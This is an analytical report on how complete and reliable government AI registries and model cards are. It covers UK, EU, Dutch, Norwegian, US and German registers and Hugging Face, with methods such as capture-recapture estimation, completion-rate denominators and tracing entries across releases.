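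A zero is still ambiguous unless someone vouches for it. The Ministerie van Algemene Zaken, the prime minister's department, told parliament that it had finished an inventory of its algorithms in 2024, assessed the impact of each and found one impactful algorithm. It registered that one and said it had nothing left to plan. This is close to what tax offices call a nil return, a signed statement that there is nothing more to declare. The statement may be wrong, but a checker can test it, and an official who signs it has a reason to ask around first. A registry operator could require one every year from every body that should report, with very little effort.

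### The British records

UK public bodies use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), to describe tools that significantly influence decisions or deal directly with the public. The government introduced it as a voluntary scheme in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024.

Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) gives a total of 59 records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the two and a half years before. Records were also slow to arrive after the standard became mandatory. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official responsible for getting departments to use it, told the Open Government Partnership that agreement in a meeting doesn't mean teams will immediately submit their records. Her team drew up a plan for approaching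 departments, and PublicTechnology's *Algorithmic transparency requirement added to digital spend controls* (2025) reports that almost 30 records then appeared within two months. The government also wrote the requirement into its controls on departments' digital spending.

By April 2026 the total was 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site. Das and Guha worked with 133 records that summer.

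*Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the government kept its promise to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March of that year. This is progress, but it doesn't show that coverage is complete. Departments drew up the list of tools themselves, so a tool that no department identified doesn't count as missing. The promise also left out the public bodies attached to departments, some of which deal with far more people than the departments do.

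In February 2026 an MP asked whether the UK government keeps a cross-government register of AI systems. The minister, Ian Murray, pointed to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in a reply reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). An EU database contains 135 uses of AI by UK public bodies, slightly more than the government's own repository, and Das and Guha found only six that appear in both.

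### Estimating the total from two lists

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how much is missing from both. Biologists use the same trick to count fish in a lake. They catch some, tag them and let them go, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch have tags, then the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Statisticians call this method capture-recapture. With registries, list A is the first catch, list B is the second, and an entry on both lists is a fish with a tag:

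estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) ÷ entries on both lists

Das and Guha published the numbers needed for this estimate but did not make it themselves. They compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, the EU database that includes the 135 UK uses. They used record linkage to propose matching entries, then reviewed them by hand. Across all their comparisons, which also included a second international database, they confirmed 81 matches from 490 candidate pairs.

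In Norway, the national register had 179 entries and Tech Watch had 65, with 48 in both. The national register therefore contained 74% of the Tech Watch entries. If it also contained 74% of all systems, the total would be about 242 (179 × 65 ÷ 48). The two lists together describe 196 systems, so about 46 would be on neither.

| Country | National register | Tech Watch | On both | Estimated total | Implied coverage of the national register |
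|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 | 74% |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 | 21% |
| UK | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,990 | 4% |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,100 | 5% |

The Norwegian estimate is plausible, but the Dutch estimate of 28,100 is not. It would mean about 55 systems for each of the 513 organisations in the register, while the organisations that the Dutch auditors surveyed reported about six AI systems each, including the ones they had dropped. The Dutch estimate is fairly close to the 34,000 implied by the Open State Foundation's 2%, but this doesn't support either number, because the errors in the Dutch calculation are unrelated to how many algorithms exist.

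One problem is that chance can change the estimate a lot when few entries match. The Dutch estimate is based on only nine matches, so two more would lower it to about 23,000 and two fewer would raise it to about 36,200. The same change in Norway would keep the estimate between 233 and 253. In the US comparison, the second international database had ten entries and one match, which gives an estimate of 36,110 uses. Mexico and Uruguay had no matches, so the formula would divide by zero and gives no estimate.

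The bigger problem is that the formula depends on assumptions that these lists don't meet.

Both lists have to cover the same kind of thing at the same time, because entries that could never appear on the other list make the estimated total too high. The Dutch register covers algorithms in general, including ones that follow fixed rules, while Das and Guha used only the Tech Watch entries where AI was the main technology. The lists also differ on how far along a system has to be. About 91% of the Dutch register's entries describe systems in operation, while 41% of all Tech Watch entries are pilots.

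**Complete matching.** The formula counts a missed match as two separate systems, which also raises the total. Das and Guha left out ambiguous pairs, which is sensible if the aim is to be sure of each match. They warn that differences in language, naming and how registers group systems may have hidden other matches. For example, one register might list a city's parking enforcement as a single system while another lists the cameras and the software separately.

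The estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a system's chance of being on the other. If the people who compile Tech Watch found some Norwegian cases by reading the Norwegian register, the overlap is larger than it should be and the estimated total is too low. Well-known systems cause the same error because they tend to appear on every list. The estimate can also be too high, if offices that have reported to one database think they have done their duty and don't report to the other.

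The Dutch estimate depends heavily on the first two assumptions, as some invented numbers show. Suppose only 400 of the 1,507 Dutch entries are AI systems of the kind that Tech Watch collects. The estimate falls from 28,100 to about 7,470. If half of the 168 Tech Watch entries are also pilots that the Dutch register wouldn't take, it falls further to about 3,730. If the reviewers also missed nine true matches, it falls to about 1,870. None of these totals is a finding, but the estimate varies by a factor of 15 depending on facts that nobody has checked.

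A subtler problem with Norway's figures is that the national register covers pilots better than other entries. According to Das and Guha, 68.8% of the Norwegian Tech Watch entries with a match were pilots, compared with 35.3% of those without one, which works out at 33 of 48 and 6 of 17. The register therefore contained 33 of the 39 pilots on Tech Watch's list (85%) but only 15 of the other 26 entries (58%), so it makes little sense to apply a single rate of 74% to both groups. A better estimate would split both lists by stage and run the formula on each part, which requires the two databases to define a pilot in the same way.

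Neither fault can be corrected from the published totals, and they may pull in opposite directions, so 242 could be too high or too low. Even with clean data, the formula would miss any system whose owner keeps it off every list, because that system has no chance of appearing on either one. Capture-recapture therefore estimates how many ordinary systems the lists missed and is nearly useless for secret ones.

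The unmatched entries are often more useful than the estimate. Tech Watch has 17 Norwegian entries with no confirmed match in the national register. Someone can write to the 17 offices and ask whether the system exists, whether it is still running and whether it is in the register under another name. This would take longer in the UK, with 129 unmatched entries, or the Netherlands, with 159, but a random sample of 30 would give a fair idea of how many are missing from the register. Das and Guha caution that an unmatched entry does not prove that the system is missing.

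### Opting out of the EU's high-risk database

The EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk AI systems. Annex III of the law lists high-risk uses in areas such as policing and migration. Providers, the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed, must register a system before they sell it or put it into service. This rule appears in the European Commission's *Article 49*, an online edition of the law as amended up to 27 July 2026. Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system, but private companies that use one do not have to.

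The database is still a self-reported registry. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, providers and public authorities enter their own data, and the Commission runs the database and offers them technical support. The article does not require the Commission to check what they enter.

A provider can avoid the high-risk rules by concluding that its system, although on the Annex III list, isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Most registries would then leave the system out. Here the provider must still register it and state which of the law's exemption conditions it relies on. This is clever design, because the provider has to claim the exemption publicly. A checker could sort the exempt systems by provider and see whether one company claims an exemption for nearly everything it sells.

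The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, has since deleted two of the nine points that a provider of an exempt system had to submit, including a short summary of the grounds for the exemption. Under the remaining fields, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VIII*, the provider names the condition for the exemption but no longer has to explain why it applies. Checkers can still spot a pattern of exemptions, but they have to ask the provider or a regulator to find out whether any particular one is justified.

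A provider that decides its product falls outside Annex III altogether does not register it, so the database looks the same as if the product did not exist. Finding such a product requires a second source, such as a sales brochure that describes software for ranking job applicants.

Police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries there omit the usual description of the system's data and logic. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed public entry could help people evade a police tool. But governments rely on AI a lot in these areas. In the Dutch auditors' survey, the police used 23 AI systems, more than any other organisation, and the next highest used 10. The Commission could publish the number of closed entries by country and type of use without revealing anything about a particular tool.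 Outsiders could then at least ask why a large country had registered none.

Safety systems for critical infrastructure such as water and electricity go into national databases instead, so even a complete EU database would not give an EU-wide count.

The main database was still a pilot site in August 2026. The rules for new high-risk systems were originally due to apply from that month, but the Commission's Omnibus proposal would delay them until as late as December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. In the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the pilot site, the first answer limits the duty to register to high-risk systems, but a later one extends it to exempt systems. A provider who stops reading after the first answer would leave out an exempt system in good faith.

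## Measuring blanks and empty answers

An entry can belong in the registry and appear only once, yet give a reader almost no information. People usually measure this with a completion rate, the share of fields that reporting bodies have filled in. Two careful people can get rates of 64% and 35% from the same column, because the result depends on which entries they expect to have an answer and what they count as one.

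### Questions that an entry did not have to answer

Das and Guha distinguish structural omissions, where the form has no field for the information, from reporting omissions, where the reporting body left a field empty. For example, only the Dutch and US registers have a field for risks, so an Argentine entry with nothing about risk doesn't show that its author held anything back. Only the registry operator can fix a structural omission, by changing the form.

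A field can also apply to only some entries. Das and colleagues read OMB's guidance and the US inventory's data dictionary, which defines each field and when an agency must fill it in. For every entry, they labelled each field as required, not required, optional or unspecified.

The VA's 2025 entry for the GE Logiq E10, an ultrasound scanner, shows why an empty cell should count as a blank only if an answer was required. The VA had to report how it acquired the scanner and whether the use involves personal information. It answered the first question and left the second blank. It did not have to report an impact assessment because it had classified the scanner as not high-impact, and a link to source code was optional for everyone. The entry therefore has one real blank among these four questions, even if the impact assessment and source code cells are also empty.

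Sometimes nobody can tell whether a question applied. NASA's 2024 entry for navigation software on the Perseverance Mars rover gave the stage of development as "In production", which was not one of the form's five options. Whether the privacy question applied depended on the stage, so Das and colleagues labelled it unspecified. The Department of Commerce caused the same problem in an entry for GitHub Copilot when it left blank the question that would have shown whether the tool was exempt. A checker should count such cases separately instead of guessing. A rate based on required answers can't be calculated for the 2023 release, which had no data dictionary.

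### Six answer states

Das and colleagues used a script to sort every answer into one of six states. The script standardized spaces, capitals and dashes, then compared the text with fixed lists.

| State | What the script puts there |
|---|---|
| Present | Any text that fits none of the other states |
| No | "No", "none", "false", "none of the above" |
| Not applicable | "N/A", "not applicable" |
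| Blank | An empty cell, or a leftover from software such as "null" or empty brackets |
| Unknown | "Unknown", "TBD", "to be determined", "not available" |
| Withheld | "Withheld", "redacted for cybersecurity purposes" |

"No" counts as an answer, and it is sometimes the most useful one in the file, as when an agency admits that a tool has no appeal process. "Not applicable" needs a second look when the question was required, because either the answer or the rule that made the question required is wrong. "Withheld" may be legal, so the sensible follow-up is to ask which law the agency relied on.

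The script counts an answer as present if it begins with "N/A" and goes on to explain why. It also has to match whole words, since "not applicable" and "Northern district" both begin with "no".

The script does not assess the content of answers. It would class the OECD.AI overview that reads "To be determined" as unknown, but the DHS statement that impacts "will be identified" in a later assessment as present, though the two are equally uninformative. Empty answers therefore need a separate check.

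### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a city's register lists 100 tools and asks how a resident can appeal against a decision, but the rules require an answer only for the 20 tools that are both high-risk and in use.

| State | The 20 required entries | The other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 8 | 0 |
| No | 2 | 0 |
| Not applicable | 1 | 50 |
| Blank | 6 | 30 |
| Unknown | 2 | 0 |
| Withheld | 1 | 0 |

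Three of the eight present answers are the same stock sentence about following city policy. The completion rate could be any of the following:

| What counts as complete | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, all entries | 64 ÷ 100 | 64% |
| Any text, required entries | 14 ÷ 20 | 70% |
| Present or no, all entries | 10 ÷ 100 | 10% |
| Present or no, required entries | 10 ÷ 20 | 50% |
| The same, without the stock sentence | 7 ÷ 20 | 35% |

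Most of the 64% comes from 50 offices that typed "not applicable" into a question they could have skipped. The 10% is unfairly low because it counts as failures 80 entries that didn't require an answer. The last two rates are the useful ones, and the difference between them is the share of required answers that are filled in but contain no information.

Even a good rate can mislead if the reporting body controls the denominator. If the city reclassified the six blank tools as low-risk, the second rate would rise from 70% to 100% and the fourth from 50% to 71%, with no new information added to the registry. The operator should publish the counts, such as "10 of 20", next to the percentage, and a checker should ask about any sudden fall in the number of required entries.

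If a published score gives credit for any text except "unknown", an office that doesn't know the answer will learn to paste in a stock sentence. It is better to list "unknown" answers separately and ask when the office expects to know.

### Completion rates across registers

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records by reducing the various forms to 23 possible fields and calculating how often each available field was filled. Of the 187 combinations of a register and a field, 115 (61.5%) had a value in every eligible record, and 24 (12.8%) had one in fewer than half. Most fields are therefore either reliably filled or not on the form, and the serious gaps are in a small number of fields.

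Multiplying the number of fields by the mean completion rate gives a rough idea of how many fields a typical entry fills in.

| Register | Fields on the form, of 23 | Mean completion | Fields filled per entry, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 21 | 54.9% | 11.5 |
| Singapore | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| Argentina | 5 | 100% | 5 |

Argentina ties for the highest completion rate and the US has the lowest, but a typical US entry has more than twice as many completed fields as an Argentine one. The US could raise its rate by deleting its least-answered questions, but readers would then learn less. The number of questions on a form is just as easy to game, because a government can add questions that agencies leave blank.

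Multiplying the two is better than using either alone, but it still gives every field equal weight. Every register asks for the system's name and the responsible organisation, which are easy to supply, and a filled name counts as much as a filled account of risks. A register could easily score well on the product and omit everything a person affected by a decision needs. A checker who wants to measure openness should choose a handful of questions in advance, such as those on risks, appeals and outside evaluation, and report the rate for each.

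The US average also depends on which entries are counted, because only about 227 of the 3,611 entries in 2025 had to answer the nine high-impact questions. Counting the rest as blank on those questions would lower the average a lot, even though they weren't required to answer.

### Blanks in the US inventory

GAO checked the inventories that large civilian agencies had prepared for fiscal year 2022 and published the results in December 2023. Of 23 agencies, 20 had submitted an inventory and three reported having no AI uses. Each entry had to include a contact, a summary, the stage of development and a few other basic facts. Five of the 20 inventories had all the required information for every entry, and the other 15 had gaps or inaccuracies.

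The five complete inventories came from the Education and Justice departments, the Social Security Administration, the National Science Foundation and the government's personnel office. Together they had 19 of the 1,241 entries, and none had more than six. Completing four entries is much easier than completing NASA's 390, so saying that "a quarter of agencies were complete" makes the inventory as a whole sound more complete than it was.

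Stage of development was the weakest field. Agencies gave no stage for 346 entries and a stage not listed on the form for another 151, so about 40% of entries had no usable answer. A script that only looked for empty cells would have missed the 151 unlisted answers.

The agencies gave GAO several reasons for the faults in their inventories, including staff errors, different readings of the instructions and an expectation that a project's stage would soon change. The VA had entered "FDA approved" as a stage because, its officials said, none of the options fitted and the form had no "other". Adding that option might have fixed the problem, but auditing the VA's staff would not have. These explanations are also self-reported, and an agency is unlikely to tell an auditor that it preferred not to disclose something.

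GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. As of GAO's last status update, in 2024, all 15 recommendations were still open. DHS and the VA had sent in their 2023 inventories as evidence of progress, but GAO found that both still had gaps.

The 2025 release has fewer blanks overall, partly because OMB reworded some questions. But agencies left the question about potential impacts, which asks what could go wrong, blank in 102 (44.9%) of the deployed high-impact entries. The VA accounted for 94 of the 102, so the 44.9% mostly reflects one department's filing. All other agencies together left the question blank in eight of at most 133 entries, a rate of 6% or a little more.

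The question about operator training has a similar pattern. Agencies reported established training for only 18.1% of the deployed high-impact entries. The Justice Department reported that training was in progress for all of its entries, and the VA left the question blank for all of its entries.

The VA may have left answers blank because its work was unfinished, since agencies posted their entries before the April deadline for the risk practices. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* lists the VA among the agencies that met the requirements. According to Das and colleagues, the VA later completed its answers for most of the uses and moved the others into categories that did not need them. Anyone who judged the VA on the consolidated file could not have known which blanks were late answers. Das and colleagues recommend that public files mark pending updates differently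 from blanks, and mark cases where a requirement has ended.

### Answers that are filled but empty

Fewer blanks do not always mean more information. Among US entries that had to report which demographic variables a tool uses, such as age or sex, the share left blank fell from 57.6% in 2024 to 34.5% in 2025, but the number of entries that named any variables also fell, from 65 to 36. Some agencies filled the field with a general assurance that the tool "utilizes one or more of the demographic variables listed" and complies with the law.

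The clearest case of repeated text involves a category called "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact". An agency uses it for a tool that appears high-impact but, in the agency's view, does not meet the definition, and must explain why. In 2025, 109 of the 110 such entries had an explanation, so the field is 99% complete by the usual measure.

The Justice Department gives the same explanation for all 32 tools, a sentence that begins "Does not produce an output that serves as a principal basis for decisions". This is OMB's definition with "not" added. It may be true of all 32, but readers can't tell whether anyone looked at each tool individually.

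Across all agencies, the 109 explanations contain 69 distinct texts. Das and colleagues take this as a sign that many agencies may have assessed broad types of tools instead of individual ones. The evidence for this is stronger for the Justice Department than for the other agencies. Without its 32 entries, the remaining 77 explanations contain 68 distinct texts, so only nine are repeats.

| Group | Explanations | Distinct texts | Distinct share |
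|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 109 | 69 | 63% |
| Justice Department | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| All other agencies | 77 | 68 | 88% |

Even an explanation with distinct wording can be empty. Several Department of Energy entries explained only that the tool was in development and that nobody had determined its impact. By contrast, Customs and Border Protection described its facial matching at airline check-in as "an option for travelers, not a requirement", a claim that a checker could test at an airport.

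An answer's length is a poor guide to whether it is empty. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* criticizes the 2025 inventory's descriptions for typically being one sentence long. The criticism is fair for the file as a whole, but a short answer such as "trained on 40,000 chest X-rays from three hospitals" would be informative, and the Justice Department's empty answer is a fairly long sentence.

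### Finding repeated text automatically

To find exact repeats, the checker standardises the characters and spacing in one field at a time and counts how many entries share each text. Das and colleagues did this before they arrived at 69. Converting the text to lower case and removing punctuation would catch a few more repeats. Sorting the counts from highest to lowest puts the stock sentences at the top. An ordinary spreadsheet can do all of this for a few thousand entries.

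An exact count treats answers that differ only in the name of the tool as distinct. Two invented examples are "Impact will be assessed before deployment of the Triage Tool" and "Impact will be assessed before deployment of the Claims Tool". Replacing each entry's own title with a placeholder before counting makes these answers identical.

When titles and text don't match neatly, the checker can break each answer into overlapping runs of three words. Each of the two sentences above has eight runs. They share six of the ten distinct runs, so their similarity is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6. Unrelated answers usually score close to zero. Choosing the cutoff takes judgement, and someone should read a sample of pairs on either side of it, as with the duplicate scores.

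The checker should also compare answers with texts the reporting body did not write, such as the form's instructions, the legal definition and the vendor's product page. This comparison would have caught the Justice Department's sentence even if only one entry had used it.

A person then has to read the answers the script flagged, because some repetition is legitimate. Ten offices that use the same product should name the same vendor, and a department may have one appeals process for everything. A useful test is to count an answer as empty if the question asked about a particular tool and the answer would still be true in another tool's entry.

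A reporting body can evade the script by rewording the sentence each time, which a language model can do in seconds. Repeated text is therefore good evidence of haste, but a body that varies its text has not necessarily taken care.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a large model hub, doesn't require developers to complete a fixed form for their model cards. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models that were on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those models received 90.5% of all downloads.

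Liang and colleagues then searched the cards for keywords that indicate each standard section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

These rates cover only models with a card. Across all 74,970 models, the share with a limitations section falls from 17.4% to about 7%.

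Developers left out the sections that might put people off a model, but those sections also take the most thought, so the pattern doesn't show why they left them out. Of the 639 environmental sections, 542 matched the template of one of two tools that build a model, track its emissions and write part of its card. This text is repetitive but probably useful, because the tools measure emissions as they build the model.

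Later studies find that more models have cards, but they don't clearly show that the cards are fuller. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 67% of about two million models had a card. The median card had 238 words, but the 67% includes cards as short as 11 characters.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used a tool to turn the pages of 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads, into structured parts lists like those used for software. Of these models, 99.99% had a description, but only 211 descriptions, or 0.22%, contained anything beyond placeholder text. Technical limitations appeared for 16.74% of the models, close to an earlier study's 17.4% from 2022, though the two studies used different models and methods.

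Some of those gaps come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is implausible. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards by hand and found sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. The card for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for example, has a section on intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts text may affect which fields appear. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% across thousands of entries is a reason to test the script before attributing the result to the people who wrote the entries.

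The method of counting also seems to explain why studies disagree about evaluation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 cards, while Liang and colleagues found evaluation in 15.4% using keywords. The 100 cards came from varied models and did not cover the whole site, and a number in a table may count as a metric without being in an evaluation section. Interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs, was missing from more than 80% of the 100 cards.

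Liang and colleagues also tested whether a fuller card affects a model's popularity. They chose 42 popular models with no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, spending roughly 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded the cards in two batches a week apart and compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. A control group of 92 similar models kept their old cards.

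Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group had no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as their control group's 2.4%. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. But Thanksgiving 2022 fell on 24 November, within the three weeks after both uploads, so the holiday doesn't explain why the batches differed. With so few models, a couple of unusual ones could have produced the 29%. The experiment therefore gives developers only a tentative reason to write fuller cards.

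The 40 minutes may be the more useful result for a registry operator. At that rate, one person could draft cards for 100 important models in about 67 hours, and the developers would only have to correct them. Software could shorten the work, but it needs enough source material. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a language model that drafts cards from a model's files and its research paper, and the drafts had considerably more empty sections without the paper.

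*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared 500 model cards by hand with the performance of the models they described and found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and its model's performance. Some models with thorough cards did not do well, so a buyer who uses completeness to choose between two models still has to test them.

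## Tracing how entries change between releases

When a registry publishes a new file each year, a checker can compare two accounts of the same system. If they differ, the system may have changed, someone may have rewritten the entry, or the registry operator may have changed the questions. Even if they match, the newer entry may be out of date.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began using a high-impact real-time translation service in immigration interviews in June 2025. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), DHS still listed the service as not yet deployed when it posted its inventory in January 2026, and corrected the entry that July, a year after ICE began using it.

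Changes to the reporting form affect every entry at once. The US inventory had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Das and colleagues found 26 topics that appear in more than one release, but only eight in all three. For 2025, OMB dropped a question about whether an AI could carry out a decision without direct human involvement. In 2024, more than 60% of the answers to that question were "no". The 2025 file has no answers to it, although the systems may work exactly as before.

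A reworded question can also make it look as if practice has changed. Das and colleagues followed 425 AI uses for which agencies reported the developer in both years. The share with some in-house development rose from 60.0% to 77.4%. OMB had reworded the answer options between the two reports, which probably explains much of the rise, since it is unlikely that one in six existing systems gained in-house developers within a year.

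### What three linked releases show

Because entries lacked persistent identifiers, Das and colleagues had to use record linkage, which matched 254 uses between 2023 and 2024, 1,332 between 2024 and 2025, and 150 across all three years.

The 1,332 links cover about 62% of the 2024 entries. The other 801 entries may describe tools that agencies dropped, renamed, merged or split. An office that renames a tool has probably rewritten the rest of its entry too, so the linked entries may understate how much the inventory changed.

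Linking entries between releases gives a checker some leads that are easy to follow up. Of 584 linked uses listed as in operation in 2024, 450 were still listed that way in 2025, 80 were listed as retired, and 21 were listed as in pilot or at an earlier stage. Three of the 26 uses listed as retired in 2024 were listed as in pilot or operation a year later. In each of these last 24 cases, either the agency withdrew or revived the tool or one of the two entries was wrong, and an email to the agency could settle which.

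### Leaving the high-impact category

In 2024 agencies rated uses as rights-impacting, safety-impacting, both or neither. In 2025 OMB replaced these ratings with a single high-impact category, so every agency had to classify its uses again. Of the 272 linked uses in the top group in 2024, 44 were no longer in it in 2025.

| Rating in 2024 | Linked uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but not | Not high-impact | Share that left |
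|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights-impacting | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 24% |
| Safety-impacting | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 35% |
| Both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 9% |
| Total | 272 | 228 | 16 | 28 | 16% |

Not all 44 changes are suspicious, since OMB rewrote the definition and some 2024 ratings were probably too cautious. But readers can't tell which ratings those were. Agencies had to explain moving a use to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", but not the larger change of moving it straight to "not high-impact". They gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved straight to "not high-impact", including all of the VA's.

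A required explanation doesn't always help either. The Justice Department described the outputs of LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial records search, in the same words in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it moved the product out of the top group and explained the change with its stock sentence about the principal basis for decisions. The department had left the impact assessment question blank for Accurint in 2024, and after the move it no longer had to answer the question.

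Few uses moved in the other direction. Of 1,045 linked uses that agencies rated as neither rights- nor safety-impacting in 2024, only 13 became high-impact. Another 44 became "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact", which obliged the agency to write something about them. As with the DHS downgrades, a narrower definition alone could explain the imbalance.

The high-impact share of the inventory fell from roughly 16% in 2024 to 12% in 2025, according to FedScoop, but reclassification explains little of the fall. Among the 1,332 linked uses, the number in the top category fell only from 272 to 249. Of the remaining 2,279 entries in the 2025 file, 196 are high-impact, or about 9%, so the share fell mainly because many lower-impact entries were added.

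Agencies kept reclassifying uses after posting their 2025 inventories. Around the April 2026 deadline for risk practices, the Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The change is easy to defend, because a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about a person.

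Some of DHS's July changes are harder to defend. Customs and Border Protection downgraded its Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity tool without giving a reason and erased the risk answers it had already filled in. ICE moved a licence plate tool from deployed back to pilot, although DHS had reported it as operational since September 2025, and deleted its safeguard answers. Those answers had all read "in-progress", so readers lost little information. But OMB exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration, so a checker should ask ICE how many officers use the tool and when the pilot ends. DHS also deleted its entry for AskTSA, a customer service tool in use since December 2024, without explaining why.

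### One department's gains and another's losses

Das and colleagues also compared answers to questions that agencies had to answer for the same AI use in both years. This removes the effect of rule changes, because any blank is an answer the agency was required to give. They counted a gain when a blank became an answer and a loss when an answer became a blank.

| Question | Uses that had to answer in both years | Gains | Gains from the Justice Department | Losses | Losses from the VA |
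|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What data the tool uses | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |
| Whether it involves personal information | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| Whether it has security approval to operate | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |

Across four such questions, the Justice Department accounted for 89% of the gains and the VA for 84% of the losses. Whether an entry became more or less informative therefore depended mostly on which department filed it. On personal information, the Justice Department went from leaving every required answer blank to filling in all of them. The VA answered for nearly all of its uses in 2024 but for none of the 159 linked ones in 2025.

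An average can hide changes in individual entries. Das and colleagues found that 46.2% of the entries that had to answer the security question did so in 2024, and 46.0% in 2025. A reader comparing only those two figures would conclude that little had changed.

Counting blanks also misses answers that have reversed. The Department of the Interior went from mostly reporting security approval (75.4%) to mostly reporting none (88.4%), and 52 of its linked uses changed from yes to no. It seems unlikely that 52 tools lost their approval in a year. Approval can be granted to a larger system that contains the AI, so the department may have started to read the question differently.

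Changes on this scale probably come from a decision at headquarters, such as a new template or a new reading of an instruction. A checker should sort the changes by department before looking at individual tools, because the Justice Department could explain about 100 of them in one phone call.

FedScoop found that by April 2026 the VA had completed the risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. Together, these match the 94 entries with no answer on potential impacts. Sorelle Friedler told FedScoop that the VA might have been taking the same care all along and chosen to publish less, but that the missing detail made her less confident.

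### Two systems, entry by entry

The VA's Care Assessment Needs Score estimates a veteran's risk of hospital admission or death within a set period. In its 2024 entry, the VA listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results, medications and social history. It named race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status as variables in the model and stated that the score involved no personally identifiable information. In its 2025 entry, the VA left all three questions blank.

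Das and colleagues found no sign that the system itself had changed. The lost answers were useful, and one was doubtful. The VA had claimed that the system involved no personal information, but it is hard to see how that could be true of a score calculated from individual patients' records. Someone who downloaded only the 2025 file would not know the VA had made this claim, and so could not test it.

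ICE had used the Hurricane Score since February 2019 on people it was monitoring in the community during their immigration cases. The score estimated, on a scale from one to five, how likely each person was to abscond.

| Subject | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Country of origin | Listed among the model's demographic variables | Not listed |
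| Contesting an outcome | An established fallback and escalation process | Law precludes an appeal |

DHS did not explain any of these changes. If ICE removed country of origin from the model, that was a substantial change, and people who were scored earlier would want to know when it happened. If ICE removed it only from the entry, the 2025 entry was false. A list of the model's input variables, with the date of each revision, would show which of these happened.

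Both answers about contesting an outcome may be true. In 2024 OMB asked about a fallback and escalation process, and in 2025 it asked about an appeal process, so an officer might have been able to escalate a complaint even though the law allowed no formal appeal. But a person with a high score would draw very different conclusions from the two entries about whether they could contest it.

In July 2026 DHS listed the Hurricane Score as retired. It also retired an ICE résumé screening tool, probably the one behind entry DHS-2556. The old entries matter more after retirement because they are the public account of a tool that affected people for seven years.

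### The German registers

In *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) audited the two main German platforms from the outside. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, "marketplace of AI opportunities") lists AI in public administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 systems in operation and had 115 by May 2026, plus 205 in planning, decommissioning or other stages. Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform") also covers research and industry, and lists 1,305 projects. Participation in both is voluntary.

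Neither platform publishes a deadline for entries or a duty to update them. Das and colleagues cite this audit as finding that the platforms keep no earlier versions, but Peljto and colleagues say only that they could not tell from outside whether either platform records changes over time. Either way, someone who looks up a system sees only the current text and can't tell how old it is. An operator might still have earlier versions that it could publish.

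The audit used a checklist drawn from a 2025 proposal by A. Lorenz for a national German register. Under that proposal, an authority would file an entry within two weeks of putting a system into service, get an automatic reminder every four months, update the entry after any substantial change, and close it within four weeks of shutting the system down. Peljto and colleagues could not confirm any of these steps for either platform.

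Lorenz also asks for "bitemporal" records, a database term meaning that each fact has two dates, one for when it became true and one for when someone recorded it. For ICE's translation service, the dates would be June 2025 and July 2026, and the gap between them measures the drift directly.

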